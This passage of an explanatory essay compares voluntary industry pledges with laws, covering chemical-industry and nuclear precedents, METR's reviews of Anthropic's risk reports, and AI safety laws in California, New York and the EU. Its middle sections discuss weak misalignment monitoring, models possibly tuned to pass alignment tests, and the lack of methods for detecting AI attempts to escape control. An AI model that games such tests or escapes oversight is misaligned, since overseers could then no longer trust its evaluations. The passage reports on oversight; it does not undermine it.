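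Economists who later studied individual plants also found no reduction in pollution from joining. In several of their calculations, members' toxic air pollution, adjusted for output, rose by 7–9% relative to other plants. The average plant was cutting its output-adjusted pollution by about 6% a year, so the relative increase was larger than a typical year's reduction.

The industry changed the programme after this criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry also brought in new leaders for the initiative, outside checks on compliance, and a system to discipline or help companies that fell short. In later research, King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak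 found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

This more favourable judgement carries some weight because King had been one of the programme's best-known critics. But the industry made several changes at about the same time, so nobody can credit the improvement to outside verification alone.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses American nuclear plants. The institute twice passed an assessment to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that a pledge may need "informed outsiders" who are independent enough to punish a company and know enough to tell when they should. NIH had some of this power over biologists because it funded their research. But nuclear operators were also fewer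 than chemical companies and competed less, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outside punishment. AI has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely.

### Does reading a code change a decision?

A company keeps or breaks a pledge through its employees' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the written code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, affected individual decisions. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical problems. They told one group to consider the code when answering and compared its answers with those of a control group.

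Murphy-Hill's team found no significant difference. He told NC State (2018) that they had been "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions.

This does not prove that the code has no effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 84 people, so the study would usually have missed a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who chose a particular answer to one scenario. The participants also described what they would do in imaginary situations, where they gave up nothing by choosing the right answer. An employee whose manager enforces a code has more reason to follow it than a volunteer who has just read it for an experiment.

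The researchers did find that participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, although Never Work in Theory (2022) notes that this sample was very small. Seeing a company get into trouble may be more persuasive than reading a rule, or people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

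AI companies have no equivalent of the factory emissions data, so outsiders usually need a company to give them access before they can check its claims. METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the regular documents in which the company argues that its models are safe enough to use.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that there was a very low risk of a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 taking over research and development in some field and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had reached that conclusion in February, partly on the basis of a survey about how the model was used inside the company. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and badly framed, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had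 appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so the review probably changed the report, but Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for about three months.

The October review examined misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have undetected misalignment that was both severe and pervasive. It also argued that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

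In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low may not hold for later releases, because developers are working to make models more capable.

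The reviewers had read the internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any of it, but did neither.

METR had far more access for the assessment it published on 5 November, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing power, test scores and headcount. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

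METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or its models were less closely tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

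The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private report. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

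The public sentence was therefore defensible but misleading, because Anthropic had set its threshold at roughly a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

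Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company sped up could help its rivals do the same. But readers then have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without publishing it.

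METR also delivered its verdict on the July models almost four months late. By then Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The public learned more about Anthropic's risks from the reviews, but there is no public evidence that any review delayed a model or changed who could use it.

### Independence, methods and authority

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced better terms for evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a METR team now has "employee-like access", and that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the METR team has six members, who can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity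 non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Dario Amodei had promised this access in September and compared it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them; an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

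METR's published criticism is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, and Anthropic has less power over what METR publishes now that it has lost its veto. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a banking regulator can order a bank to stop doing something, while METR can only publish its opinion and hope that customers, investors or lawmakers respond.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. More authority would not solve this problem. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but they may simply have trained their models to do well on them. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and still not know whether the model was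 safe to release.

A shared body could develop better methods and apply them to every company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI standards body in July 2026, and in September the signers of the Joint Commitment promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The chemical industry agreed on standards in 1989, but the main weakness of its original Responsible Care program was that companies judged their own compliance. An AI standards body would have the same weakness if AI companies continued to judge theirs. The nuclear institute, by contrast, assessed plants itself and could pass its assessments to a regulator with the power to shut a plant.

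### How safety frameworks became legal duties

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU has written a similar requirement into the code of practice for its AI Act. All three build on documents that companies first published voluntarily.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
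| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same developers | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| At release | Publish a report that summarises the assessment of catastrophic risks | Publish a similar report | Give regulators a report on the model's risks and safeguards, if the developer follows the code |
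| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue over violations of either rule, but the law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The developer must describe how far it used outside evaluators, though it does not have to hire an outside auditor. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, who may be a regulator's best-informed sources.

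SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to break a promise quietly, but not to withdraw it publicly. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

An early dispute under SB 53 depended on how OpenAI had worded its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by leaving out safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence the model could. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not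 say whether it was investigating. Before 2026 the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word. SB 53 made it a legal matter too, although OpenAI had still written the rule and was the first to interpret it.

New York nearly adopted a stronger law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the bill close to California's law. The state cannot enforce the act until January 2027.

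The EU's code of practice covers the decision to release a model in the most detail. Companies that sign it promise to proceed with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to have independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signers still decide for themselves what counts as acceptable, but the European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission has had its full powers for only four months, which is too short for a contested case to be concluded.

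A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California. In the two-company game, a fine makes breaking a pledge more expensive, but $1 million would barely affect the choice if releasing a model first were worth hundreds of millions. California's law probably relies more on the embarrassment of a lawsuit than on the fine.

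### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

Supporters of pledges argue that companies can try out rules before legislators know enough to write them. SB 53 is good evidence for this. The act's findings state that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. Legislators could therefore require an existing practice and point to companies that had followed it and stayed in business. Signers of Europe's code likewise agree to write a framework, test models against it and report the results.

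A company that has already paid for safeguards may want its rivals to pay for them too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "played a key role" in SB 53 when this was politically risky, and that it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic's public endorsement of the bill supports the general claim, but it is harder to judge how much difference the company made.

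Critics of pledges answer that companies often regulate themselves to avoid outside regulation. Economists have attributed some voluntary pollution cuts to the growing threat of regulation, and the scientists at Asilomar hoped to avoid a law. The White House commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later Congress was still arguing over draft legislation.

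One of those drafts, a leaked Anthropic bill described by Mowshowitz, proposed federal rules that would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, also criticised Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility, but it keeps the company's more ambitious promises apart from the law that was supposed to enforce such promises.

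It is difficult to show that pledges caused the delay in Congress. American legislators were divided over AI for many other reasons, including fear of losing ground to China, and might have passed nothing even without the pledges. Pledges did not stop the EU from legislating. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the main AI companies had a safety framework, and the act became law in 2024.

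There is better evidence that pledges influence what laws contain. American legislators have mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, which made the laws easier to pass but limited their effect. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks and to withhold models with intolerable risks. California and New York turned the promise to publish into a legal duty. New York's original bill would have imposed a similar duty to withhold such models, but legislators dropped that provision.
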